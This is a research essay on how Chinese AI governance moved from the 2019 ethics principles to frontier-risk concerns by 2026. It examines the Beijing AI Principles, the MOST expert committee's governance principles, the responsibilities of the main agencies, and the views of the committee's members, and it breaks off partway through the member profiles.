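# From AI ethics principles to frontier risk in Chinese governance research, 2019 to 2026

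## How China makes AI policy, and what "ethics" and "safety" mean in it

Chinese work on artificial intelligence (AI) governance began largely with ethics. In 2019 research institutes in Beijing and an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published principles for responsible AI, and in 2021 the committee added ethical norms. These documents mostly covered familiar concerns in AI ethics, namely privacy, fairness and who is responsible for what an AI system does. After 2023 many of the same scholars and institutions took up frontier risk, the risk from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. This includes large-scale misuse, such as using AI to help build weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Risk is usually called catastrophic when the possible harm is on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse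 of essential systems.

Chinese work on frontier risk may have grown out of the earlier work on AI ethics. But frontier risk could also have reached Chinese policy from abroad, or through agencies that had little to do with ethics, and the overlap in people might look much the same either way. Eight cases, from the first ethics principles to the policy research of 2026, offer some evidence on the question. Understanding them requires some knowledge of which parts of the Chinese state handle AI, and of the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

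### The 2017 plan

On July 20, 2017 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan is mostly an industrial strategy that aims to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that it also set a timetable for rules. China was to have ethical norms and regulations "in some areas" by 2020. By 2025 it was to have a first system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI security, followed by a more complete system of laws and norms by 2030.

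The plan puts ethics and security under separate headings. Under the first, which also covers law, the State Council asked for a code of conduct for people who design AI products, an ethical framework for human-machine collaboration, and better assessment of AI's potential hazards. It also wanted China to study shared international problems such as "robot alienation", an unexplained phrase that is about as close as the passage comes to loss of control. The second heading covers national security, early warning, testing and certification, but it also includes a "long-term focus on the impact on social ethics".

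The plan called for AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". President Xi Jinping used nearly the same words in a 2018 speech. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) treats the speech as setting a general direction for officials, who then had to work out the details. In the plan, the phrase follows a list of worries about jobs, law, privacy and international relations, so "controllable" probably did not refer to loss of control, as readers of the English-language debate on AI safety might assume. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) argues that when senior leaders later used the phrase, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology.

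The State Council gave MOST the job of carrying out the plan, with an implementation office inside the ministry and an advisory committee on AI strategy. This largely explains why AI ethics became a subject for the science ministry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had only a marginal role in AI then, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025).

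### Who does what

By the end of 2021, three Chinese agencies were each pursuing a different idea of what governing AI involved. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) compares the three approaches.

MOST took the lightest approach, relying on researchers and companies to supervise themselves. In July 2021 it published guidelines asking universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal committees on the ethics of technology, and two months later its expert committee released the ethical norms. The norms are soft law, meaning official principles, norms or guidelines that carry no penalty of their own. The internal committees were meant to do ethics review, which means approving, amending or rejecting research projects on ethical grounds. "Ethics" in Chinese AI policy therefore means two fairly different things, a list of values and a procedure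 for vetting research.

While the CAC wrote binding rules, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), focused on evaluating AI systems. In July 2021, CAICT published a white paper on "trustworthy AI" with a laboratory at the e-commerce company JD. That November, working with a government-sponsored industry alliance, it issued its first certificates, for facial recognition systems.

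Sheehan thought the CAC was clearly in the strongest position, with the most mature approach and the most bureaucratic power, and that MOST's reliance on self-supervision seemed at odds with the government's increasingly hands-on approach. The three did borrow from each other, and even in 2021 a stronger agency's document could include parts of the ethics program. A three-year road map for governing algorithms, which the CAC led and other agencies co-signed, mentions trustworthy algorithms and company ethics committees. Sheehan guesses that the other two ministries asked for these references.

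The CAC's three main rules date from 2021 to 2023. The first, signed in December 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in a news or video feed. Providers must spread "positive energy" and adjust lists of trending topics by hand, but they must also let users switch personalization off and protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The second, signed in November 2022, covers "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, and requires labels on generated content. The third covers generative AI such as chatbots. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which no developer could reliably achieve, and the final version of July 2023 was milder. All three rules use the algorithm registry, where developers file information about their systems and submit a safety/security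 self-assessment. These assessments had little to do with frontier risk. Sheehan writes that they were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. Singer and Sheehan describe CAC audits of chatbots that focused on how the systems answered politically sensitive questions.

The division of labor has shifted since. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Chinese-American summit of May 2026, China's leaders worried about falling behind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They gave the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, an unpublicized role in coordinating AI policy across ministries. Sheehan is open about how much of this account is informed guesswork. The change at MOST matters most for the ethics work. A 2023 reorganization made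 it the office of a new Party commission on science and technology, and Sheehan expected at the time that its profile in AI governance might rise. Three years later, Sheehan found it less involved in domestic regulation and more of an adviser to the leadership on where the science is going. MIIT took the lead even on ethics review, which MOST had championed, when the government turned it into a final regulation. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that an MIIT vice minister, Xin Guobin, told a press conference in August 2026 that several cities were being organized to practice AI ethics review.

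The CAC has also broadened its focus, which for most of the past five years was "content security", meaning the political risks of what AI systems produce. Sheehan writes that in roughly the last two years, it and its subordinate bodies have begun to pay attention to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI agents as well. One of those bodies, the standards committee TC260, has published a framework that lists loss of control as a risk. No agency yet has frontier risk as its main job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, concludes that no Chinese body both specializes in evaluating frontier risk and has authority across the fields it touches.

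The Communist Party leadership sits above all these agencies and works partly through commissions. The CAC is the office of one such commission, chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The leadership approves and redirects policy but seems to leave most of the drafting to others. Sheehan found no sign in 2023 that Xi was managing AI rules in detail, and could often trace individual provisions to academics and think tanks.

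Academics matter more in Chinese AI policy than a reader used to American policy might expect. They tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, while company executives are less able and less willing to lead public debate. The generative AI rules are the best-documented example of academics' influence. Scholars held roundtables on the April 2023 draft and published proposed changes, and Singer and Sheehan report that the final text reflected many of them. The scholars were not solely responsible, since companies such as Baidu were quietly lobbying for similar changes and the leadership wanted Chinese firms to catch up. Still, the example shows that expert advice can make it into a binding rule within three months, at least when the leadership already favors that direction.

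### One word for safety and security

In *此安全非彼安全* (roughly "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, complains that Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Safety is about a system harming the people and things around it through a fault, a design flaw or foreseeable misuse, while security is about threats to the system itself, such as attack, theft or tampering. Zhao's example is a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then slips in a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents describe all this as an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check whether the list of hazards was complete and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao would like engineers to use a separate word, *anbao*, for security,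 but concedes that the older usage is long established in laws and standards.

AI policy also covers content security, which fits Zhao's scheme poorly. A chatbot that discusses a banned political subject has not malfunctioned in an engineer's sense, and it may not have been attacked either. Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news outlet, puts content security and cybersecurity under security, and human control over AI under safety. Official documents often don't make this distinction. When the context doesn't show which is meant, some translators write "safety/security", as the newsletter ChinAI does for the title of a CAICT report in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

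Analysts of Chinese policy disagree about how much to read into the word *anquan*. Sheehan thinks its use in policy documents has begun to include international concerns about extreme risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution and calls the supposed convergence with Western concerns "imagined". The word is best read passage by passage, and sometimes the context helps. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Sheehan points out that the clause follows food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage on public safety and disaster relief, while AI-generated content comes up in a different section. This makes it hard to read *anquan* there as meaning only censorship. It doesn't establish which large-scale dangers the leadership had in mind, and an official explainer on the decision mentioned employment and privacy.

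A similar problem affects the line between present harms and frontier risk. Present harms are things AI systems already do to people, such as treating a group unfairly or exposing private data. Frontier risk is partly a forecast about more capable systems. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and some regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from harms that already have victims. The two categories overlap most in the idea of human control. A principle that people must stay in control of AI could require both that a doctor be able to overrule a diagnostic program and that somebody be able to shut down a system far more capable than its operators, even if its author had only the first in mind.

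### Three possible effects and four kinds of evidence

The ethics work could have been related to the later turn to frontier risk in three ways. It *eased* the turn if it left behind people, forums or accepted ideas that made the new subject easier to take up. It *channeled* the turn if it shaped how frontier risk was governed, for instance if officials came to handle loss of control through ethics committees instead of compulsory testing. Frontier risk *bypassed* the ethics work if it came in by another route, such as the CAC's standards or scientific contacts abroad. The first two can both be true of one case, and the answer can differ between cases. Bypass is a reasonable starting guess, and the other two need evidence, because AI ethics belonged to the agency with the weakest policy tools, which later stepped back from domestic rules.

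Overlap in personnel is the easiest evidence of a link between ethics and safety work to find and to overrate. If a member of an ethics committee later signs a warning about catastrophic risk, the committee work may have led to the signature, but a scholar eminent enough for the committee would probably have been invited to sign anyway. An adviser to MOST also doesn't always advance MOST's agenda. By Sheehan's account, the CAC often used experts from think tanks affiliated with MOST or MIIT when drafting its own rules. Overlap is stronger evidence when there is a record of what the person did with the earlier position, such as putting the new subject on a committee's agenda.

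Wording can be stronger evidence if it is distinctive. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) takes terms from finished rules and follows them back to their first appearances. "Algorithmic recommendation" is rare enough that Sheehan could trace it to a 2017 backlash in state media against the news app Toutiao. "Deep synthesis" is traced to the technology company Tencent, which promoted it as a replacement for "deepfakes". "Human control" is much harder to trace because people concerned with AI safety use it all over the world. Two Chinese documents that use it may have taken it from the same foreign source and have no connection to each other. A term's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same, as with "controllable".

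A shared procedure is the best sign that ethics work has channeled work on frontier risk. The CAC built the algorithm registry for recommendation feeds, then reused it for deepfakes and chatbots, so each new concern was put in a form that suited the existing filing system. If an ethics committee's checklist includes questions about loss of control, the ethics work has shaped how at least some institutions deal with frontier risk. The checklist alone would not show whether any committee has ever stopped or changed a project because of those questions, or where the questions came from, since officials can add a foreign idea to a domestic form.

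Research topics show what an institution thought worth studying, which official statements often don't. If an institute moved step by step from fairness, through human oversight, to loss of control, that would be decent evidence that its ethics work eased the move to safety. An institute that dropped fairness for loss of control might only have followed the money or the news. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 pushed researchers everywhere toward the risks of advanced AI, so a change of subject in 2023 has an obvious explanation other than ethics work. Earlier work on loss of control is harder to explain that way, and is stronger evidence if the same people were also working on ethics.

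## The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019

On May 25, 2019, a group of Chinese universities, research institutes and companies called for research into the risks of superintelligence. The call takes up two sentences at the end of the Beijing AI Principles, a fifteen-point code that otherwise mostly covers familiar AI ethics. Those sentences were published three and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot boom can't explain them, and they are some of the earliest evidence that Chinese work on AI ethics also considered frontier risk. They would be weaker evidence if the drafters had copied them from a foreign template or if nobody had acted on them afterwards.

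### The fifteen principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, available in full in English from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, contains seven principles on research and development, three on the use of AI, and five on its governance. Developers should serve humanity, respect privacy and dignity, consider the social effects of their products, and make systems as fair and explainable as they can. They should also share platforms so that nobody monopolizes data. Users should understand a system well enough to run it as its designers intended, and the people it affects should be able to give informed consent and to withdraw their data if something unexpected happens. The first governance principle recommends caution about applications that could have a huge effect on employment. The drafters didn't name an agency, set a deadline or propose a penalty.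 No ministry issued the principles, so they aren't quite soft law.

Three of the fifteen principles come close to frontier risk. Under "Control Risks", developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. The English version distinguishes the two meanings of *anquan*, calling for security for data, both safety and security for the AI system, and safety for the environment around it. Controllability is listed here as one of several engineering qualities, in a clause about deployed systems. The drafters probably weren't thinking of loss of control, because they dealt with more advanced AI in a separate clause.

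"Harmony and Cooperation" calls for cooperation across disciplines, organizations and regions, partly to "avoid malicious AI race". The drafters didn't explain who might be racing or what would make a race malicious. People who work on AI safety usually worry that competitors will skimp on precautions to get ahead. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, say that teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". The Beijing clause could refer to the same worry, but it also works as a diplomatic complaint about rivalry between the United States and China. The lead drafter's later writing leans toward the diplomatic reading. Zeng (2021) criticized countries that feared for their lead in AI or mistakenly treated its development as a zero-sum game.

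Only the last principle, "Long-term Planning", clearly concerns frontier risk. It encourages ongoing work on the "potential risks" of superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and what it calls augmented intelligence, and calls for considering "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial in the future. The code doesn't define these terms, but its lead drafter defined AGI and superintelligence in a later survey report, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023). The report defines AGI as AI that matches human intelligence in every respect and can complete all the tasks that humans can, and superintelligence as AGI that has surpassed humans in every respect. It uses "strong AI" to cover both. Augmented intelligence usually means AI that helps people think, but Zeng seems to have meant something more literal, since a slide in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI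 Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020) shows humans and machines becoming more like each other.

This clause leaves out much of what people now mean by frontier risk. By these definitions, a system that could help someone build a weapon but couldn't do everything a person can would not count as AGI. The clause also doesn't mention any specific danger, such as people losing control, and the words "catastrophic" and "existential" don't appear. The word "encourage" doesn't commit anyone to funding the research.

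### Who wrote and endorsed it

Zeng Yi, the lead drafter, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He works on brain-inspired AI and ethics, and directs the center that hosts the English text. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), an institute whose main job was to advance AI, led the release. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the city's science commission and Haidian District had launched BAAI six months earlier, in November 2018, to support scientists working on the most fundamental problems in AI.

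Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes of automation and computing technology, and an industry alliance known as AITISA endorsed the text on the day of its release. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) describes an "industrial league" involving Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Some other accounts list the three companies as individual endorsers, which may overstate what each agreed to. AITISA is easy to confuse with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a separate body that published a draft pledge on self-discipline a few days later.

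It isn't clear how far the state backed the principles. MIT Technology Review reported that BAAI had the backing of MOST and the Beijing city government. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, writes that the ministry backed the principles themselves, which BAAI drafted in consultation with a range of interested groups. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, thought the ministry had "very likely" approved the text, but this seems to be an inference. There was at least a personal link to the ministry. It issued its own principles on June 17, and New America's *Translation* lists Zeng as a member of the expert committee that wrote them.

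Sources also differ on the date. Zeng's center and Xinhua give May 25, a Saturday, while TechNode gives May 28, possibly because BAAI put the text online that day.

### Where the long-term clause came from

Nobody involved in the drafting seems to have published an account of how "Long-term Planning" got into the text. However, a paper that Zeng and two colleagues at the Institute of Automation had finished five months earlier contains a strong clue.

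Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, compared 27 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and nonprofits around the world. They chose keywords for ten topics, including privacy, fairness and safety, with AGI and superintelligence together as one topic. They used a language model trained on news text to find words with similar meanings, and counted a document as covering a topic if it contained any of that topic's words. Only one document covered all ten topics. Most left out AGI and superintelligence, a gap that Zeng, Lu and Huangfu recommended filling.

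The wording of that recommendation is very close to the Beijing clause. Its heading is "Long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and the text below it argues that "long-term planning" would allow people to prepare for "potential risks" in advance. All three phrases reappear in the two sentences of May 2019. None is distinctive alone, but the same lead author using all three about the same subject within half a year is unlikely to be a coincidence. The race clause has a smaller parallel. Zeng and colleagues classed "race avoiding", from the Asilomar principles, under collaboration, and the Beijing warning about a race appears in the principle on cooperation.

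If the paper was the immediate source, the Asilomar principles are an obvious candidate for where Zeng got the idea. The paper cites them repeatedly, and their last five items, headed "Longer-term Issues", include one on superintelligence and another on catastrophic and existential risks. If the Beijing drafters did borrow from Asilomar, they softened the wording. Under the Asilomar principles, such risks "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts", whereas the Beijing clause only encourages research.

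Zeng also had ideas that didn't come from Asilomar. The 27 documents include Zeng's own earlier Harmonious AI Principles, from 2018, which covered eight of the ten topics without much detail. The 2018 paper recommends this "harmonious" approach to others, arguing that most principles put humans at the center when they should consider humans and future AI together as "cognitive living systems". This influence on the Beijing text is clearest in "Harmony and Cooperation" and its slogan "Optimizing Symbiosis". It probably mattered for the long-term clause too, since someone who expects people to live alongside AI as another kind of living thing has a reason to think about AGI that has little to do with American worries about extinction.

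Researchers at Cambridge are a less likely source. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), including Zeng, did discuss superintelligence in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They noted that such systems "might pose catastrophic risks to human civilisation" and argued that countries should start cooperating early, because useful agreements could take decades to build. But the workshop behind the paper took place in July 2019, after the Beijing principles came out, and the passage on superintelligence is short and appears near the end, under future research. Zeng may have known the Cambridge group before the workshop. Chinese institutions also had other contacts with people worried about AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists two people from Tencent's research institute, along with staff from Cambridge's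 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at a conference on AGI in Puerto Rico in January 2019. No evidence connects them with the drafting in Beijing.

The idea most plausibly came partly from abroad and reached the Beijing text through ethics research. Zeng's team read existing ethics codes, saw that most of them ignored AGI, and then had the chance to write one that addressed it. A research center under MOST paid for the 2018 paper as part of a project on the social ethics of AI, so ministry money for ethics supported an argument for planning around superintelligence. This is decent evidence that the ethics work made frontier risk easier to take up. It also suggests that the influence ran from Zeng to the institutions, since Zeng was interested in AGI before BAAI published anything on ethics and used the principles to give the subject a place.

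### How people received it in 2019

TechNode called the principles "on the surface, a bland and unsurprising take on AI ethics", but it found more substance in them than in those the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had published days earlier, partly because they addressed the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Its more serious objection was about surveillance. It accepted that the drafters probably meant what they wrote, but found the text hard to take seriously while the Chinese government was using cameras and facial recognition to watch particular ethnic groups. It also thought the world had enough lists of principles and needed technical detail about how to build systems that follow them.

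MIT Technology Review found the text "remarkably similar" to Western frameworks, and the law firm CMS's *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019) largely agreed. The lead drafter had just spent months comparing 27 other codes, most of them Western, which makes the similarity less surprising. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) highlighted both the race clause and the long-term clause in their summary, but noted that the Chinese principles, like most such guidelines elsewhere, had no legal force.

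The long-term clause seems to have interested foreigners more than it did the Chinese state press. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 149*, Clark (2019) listed it among the highlights and suggested that the principles might show how the Chinese government would regulate AI. Xinhua's English report covers privacy, employment and inclusiveness, and quotes Zeng on the need for global coordination, but it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. One news report is thin evidence of official priorities, though it fits what BAAI did next.

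### What BAAI and Zeng did with the clause

BAAI's ethics work after 2019 was mostly about present harms. In May 2020 it published a survey of 1,137 participants on privacy during the pandemic, including when they would accept the use of their facial data. *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a set of principles that MERICS (2021), a German think tank on China, lists under BAAI's name, followed that September. It covers children's rights and healthy growth, and treats children as a vulnerable group that AI developers should take special care not to harm. It followed up within sixteen months on "Subdivision and Implementation", the Beijing principle that called for more detailed guidelines in particular fields.

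Zeng's slides from November 2020 describe the program's work on privacy and children, along with a new network on AI and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Superintelligence appears in the diagram of humans and machines converging, but there is no project on its risks. Zeng does quote a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that we "had better be quite sure" that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. People who worry about superintelligence often quote this passage. Zeng's example on the preceding slide is a food delivery platform whose scheduling algorithm pushed riders to go faster and faster and did not account for the danger of speeding. Zeng was at least well placed to see that the same basic problem, a system that pursues the wrong goal, can be a labor issue in one case and a catastrophic risk in another.

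The closest thing to research under the long-term clause is the survey on strong AI, which ran from May 18 to July 14, 2021 and produced 1,032 valid responses. Zeng's center at the Institute of Automation conducted it with the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng also founded. BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, joined the early discussions and helped reach other organizations. About 29% of respondents were AI scholars or developers, and another 27% worked in other natural sciences.

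Of all respondents, 68.41% thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77.13% thought people should develop it anyway. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have held both views. The 63 respondents with honors from BAAI or a national scientific association were slightly more likely to hold each view, at 72.13% and 79.03%. Most respondents thought strong AI was possible but distant, and 2050 was the most popular date. These figures don't represent Chinese opinion, or even the opinion of Chinese AI researchers, because the team posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it on the messaging app WeChat. People already interested in the subject were presumably more likely to fill it in.

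The survey's free-text answers are more useful for understanding how ethics and frontier risk fitted together. When the team asked what risks strong AI posed, the most common worry was that people would be unable to control it, and unemployment and inequality also came up often. Zeng and Sun grouped all of these under "ethical issues", with no separate category for safety. They recommended research on the ethics of strong AI before anyone builds it, because solutions might otherwise not be ready in time. In 2021, then, this group treated loss of control as a topic within AI ethics. The fieldwork was finished more than a year before ChatGPT came out, though the report was only published in March 2023.

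The record of BAAI's and Zeng's ethics work before 2023 includes one opinion survey but no dedicated research program on the risks of AGI. Their other work in those years had a different focus. Zeng's center built a tool that produces automated reports on the technical, ethical and social risks of AI products, and in September 2022 it published *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation*. It also kept up its connection with Cambridge through an annual workshop on cooperation between cultures. BAAI had the capacity to do more, since it helped publish over 1,470 papers in its first three years. Some of those papers may have dealt with the safety of advanced systems without being linked to the principles, so the lack of a labeled program doesn't prove that BAAI did no such work.

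The subject came up again in January 2023, when Zeng's center published *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), about a future society that would include AGI and superintelligence. ChatGPT had been out for two months by then, and BAAI held its own forum on AI safety later that year. The 2019 clause probably had little effect on the timing of the principles or the forum, but it shows that Zeng's interest in the subject did not come from the news. By February 2026, he was discussing the dangers of superintelligence with a People's Daily commentator in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

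## The national expert committee on AI governance and its members

Three weeks after the Beijing AI Principles came out, a seven-member expert committee under MOST published a national counterpart. By 2026, two of its members, Zeng Yi and Zhou Bowen, were running institutions that work on AI safety, and two others, Xue Lan and Huang Tiejun, had publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI. This is only limited evidence that ethics work led people to frontier risk, mainly because Zeng and Huang were already writing about very advanced AI before the committee existed.

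### How MOST set up the committee

Sources differ by a month on when the committee began. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019, while New America gives March. Murphy, in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, mentions a work conference on February 15, 2019, held by the office that promotes the 2017 AI plan and has representatives from 15 ministries and commissions. Both dates could be right, since officials may have agreed on the committee at that conference and appointed its members in March, but this is a guess.

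According to Xue, who chaired it, the committee's job was to research policy recommendations on AI governance and identify areas for international cooperation. It was an advisory body with no power over companies or other ministries. Its first big task was to write principles, and the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said in May that this work was under way. New America notes that Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist outside the committee, reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting.

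### The eight Governance Principles

The committee published its Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence on June 17, 2019. In brief, they are:

1. **Harmony and friendliness:** AI should improve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and not serve malicious ends.
2. **Fairness and justice:** developers should eliminate bias and discrimination from data, algorithms and products.
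3. **Inclusivity and sharing:** AI should narrow gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups, and nobody should monopolize data or platforms.
4. **Respect for privacy:** people should know how others use their data, have a choice about it and be able to withdraw permission.
5. **Safety/security and controllability:** AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and harder to tamper with.
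6. **Shared responsibility:** developers, users and others should each answer for their part, and should tell people about possible risks.
7. **Open collaboration:** countries should work toward common norms while respecting each other's approach to governance.
8. **Agile governance:** people who govern AI should find and resolve risks as the technology develops, and keep studying the risks of more advanced AI.

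The principles carry no penalties. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study of AI ethics in China, calls them the most official statement of the country's approach up to that point. It finds that some closely resemble European Union guidelines, but warns against reading every phrase as a European would. In its view, "societal security", under the first principle, means stability as the Communist Party defines it. MERICS also suspects that the references to harmony between humans and machines may reflect a wish to prepare the public for more monitoring by AI.

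Zeng gave CGTN a more innocent explanation at the launch. He said that many companies were developing "human-centric" AI, whereas China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology. Zeng had been recommending "harmonious" AI in his work since 2018, so the idea more likely came from him than from anyone planning surveillance, though officials may have liked it for their own reasons.

### What the eighth principle asks for

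The sentence on advanced AI comes at the end. In New America's translation, the committee wanted people to anticipate "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". In the Chinese text (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019), "future" describes the AI and not the risks, so a more literal translation would be "the potential risks of future, more advanced AI". The stated goal in Chinese is also AI that benefits humanity, where the translation has "society". Both differences bring the Chinese sentence somewhat closer to what people now call frontier risk.

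The committee's call for research on the risks of more advanced AI is vaguer than its counterpart in the Beijing principles, which named AGI and superintelligence. Zeng sat on the committee and had led the Beijing drafting, so he may well have brought the idea to both. It is unclear which group wrote its version first, since the committee was already drafting when the Beijing text came out in May. Either way, a ministry-appointed body was asking for this research well before ChatGPT, and anyone who later wanted to work on the subject could cite an official text that supported it.

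It is unclear whether anybody did the research. The committee didn't assign it to an institution or set a deadline, and its members seem to have been focused on other concerns. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reports that Xue listed data privacy, machine ethics, AI safety and misuse, with deepfakes as the example. Zeng also talked about deepfakes, and about engineers who lack the training to evaluate the long-term social and economic effects of what they make. A third member, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, thought that AI "is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think" and that regulators should leave room for exploration and growth.

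"Agile governance" is mainly about the speed and style of regulation. Xue explained it in April 2026 at a public meeting on Capitol Hill in Washington, after Senator Bernie Sanders asked what China was doing to regulate the risks of AI. The transcript is in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Xue said regulators should act fast and accept that their rules will have gaps, because "You can update later anyway." He also said governments and companies should stop playing cat and mouse and deal with risks together, and that officials should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

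This is a sensible way to regulate deepfakes, because an agency that gets a labeling rule wrong can fix it the following year. It suits frontier risk much less well, because there may be no chance to fix the rule if a system escapes human control or helps somebody release a pathogen. The committee seems to have partly recognized this, since it wanted people to anticipate the risks of advanced AI and not just respond to them. But the principle contains no advice on what to do if the research shows that a system is too dangerous to build.

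Xue's answer to Sanders is also some evidence that the ethics work shaped the later work. The event was about existential risk, but Xue began with a concept from 2019. He then listed China's other measures, starting with "a set of governance principles", followed by data laws, the generative AI rules and voluntary company commitments. None of these, apart perhaps from the last, has much to do with catastrophe. Xue seems to have thought the existing system could absorb the new risks, although one answer to a foreign senator can't show that Chinese officials agree.

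### Did companies follow the principles?

A year after their publication, Xue said the principles were working. Dou (2020), in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, reports that he claimed more AI companies had released internal management policies based on them. But he also wanted companies to collect less user data and protect the data they already had more strictly.

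MERICS found plenty of corporate ethics documents a year later, but its evidence offers little support for Xue's claim that the principles produced them. Tencent's code, which MERICS considers the most detailed by any Chinese company, dates from 2018. Much of the companies' research on ethics also came before the government took a serious interest. MERICS didn't test Xue's claim directly, and some companies may well have used the principles when writing policies after June 2019.

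MERICS found that few companies had turned their ethics commitments into concrete procedures. The facial recognition company Megvii, whose Yin Qi sat on the national expert committee, was one of the exceptions. Its ethics committee could reportedly investigate internally and make recommendations to the board. But one foreigner whom Megvii listed as a member said he had never joined, and MERICS couldn't tell whether the ethics committee had changed anything. MERICS also names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities.

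So a company represented on the committee provides no clear example of the principles restraining anyone. Xue's statement is reasonable evidence that companies were writing policies, but he was judging his own committee's work, and writing a policy is easier than following it. This matters for frontier risk because the later company commitments that Xue described to Sanders are voluntary too.

### The seven members

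New America listed seven members in 2019, and MERICS gave the same number in 2021, so the list is probably complete for at least the first two years. Five members came from universities or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two came from companies. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is the most useful source on Huang and Zhou. The essay is sympathetic but critical, and draws mostly on Chinese-language speeches and papers.

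| Member | Role in 2019 | Latest known role | Public position on frontier risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan (chair) | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University | Also dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Joined a warning about existential risk in April 2026 | Institute for AI International Governance |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | President of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance | Joined the same warning | Institute for AI International Governance |
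| Huang Tiejun | Peking University | Also chairman of BAAI | Concerned about AGI, but now prefers stronger defenses to slower development | Logogram |
| Zhou Bowen | JD.com | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Wants safety to advance as fast as capabilities | Logogram |
| Li Renhan | Shanghai University | Unclear | Skeptical in 2019 that AI was so uncontrollable | Zhang |
| Gao Qiqi | East China University of Political Science and Law | Unclear; led its Institute of Political Science in 2020 | Unclear; in 2020 discussed privacy, security and inequality | Dou |
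| Yin Qi | Megvii | Unclear | Unclear | New America |

**Zeng Yi** has the most continuous record. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists his appointments to expert groups on AI ethics at UNESCO, from 2020 and 2022, and at the World Health Organization, from 2019, as well as to the United Nations' advisory body on AI. By April 2026 he was president of an institute with "safety" in its name and was speaking about existential risk in Washington. He seems to have taken up frontier risk while continuing his ethics work. His 2018 paper on AI principles shows that he didn't get the idea from the committee, though the committee may have given him a larger audience.

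**Huang Tiejun** started even earlier, with a 2015 article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He argued that there was no fundamental obstacle to building one. He was mostly hopeful but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen." In 2021, while the committee was still active, he and six other researchers wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. They traced these risks to models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and what they called "uncontrollability of consciousness", which roughly corresponds to loss of control.

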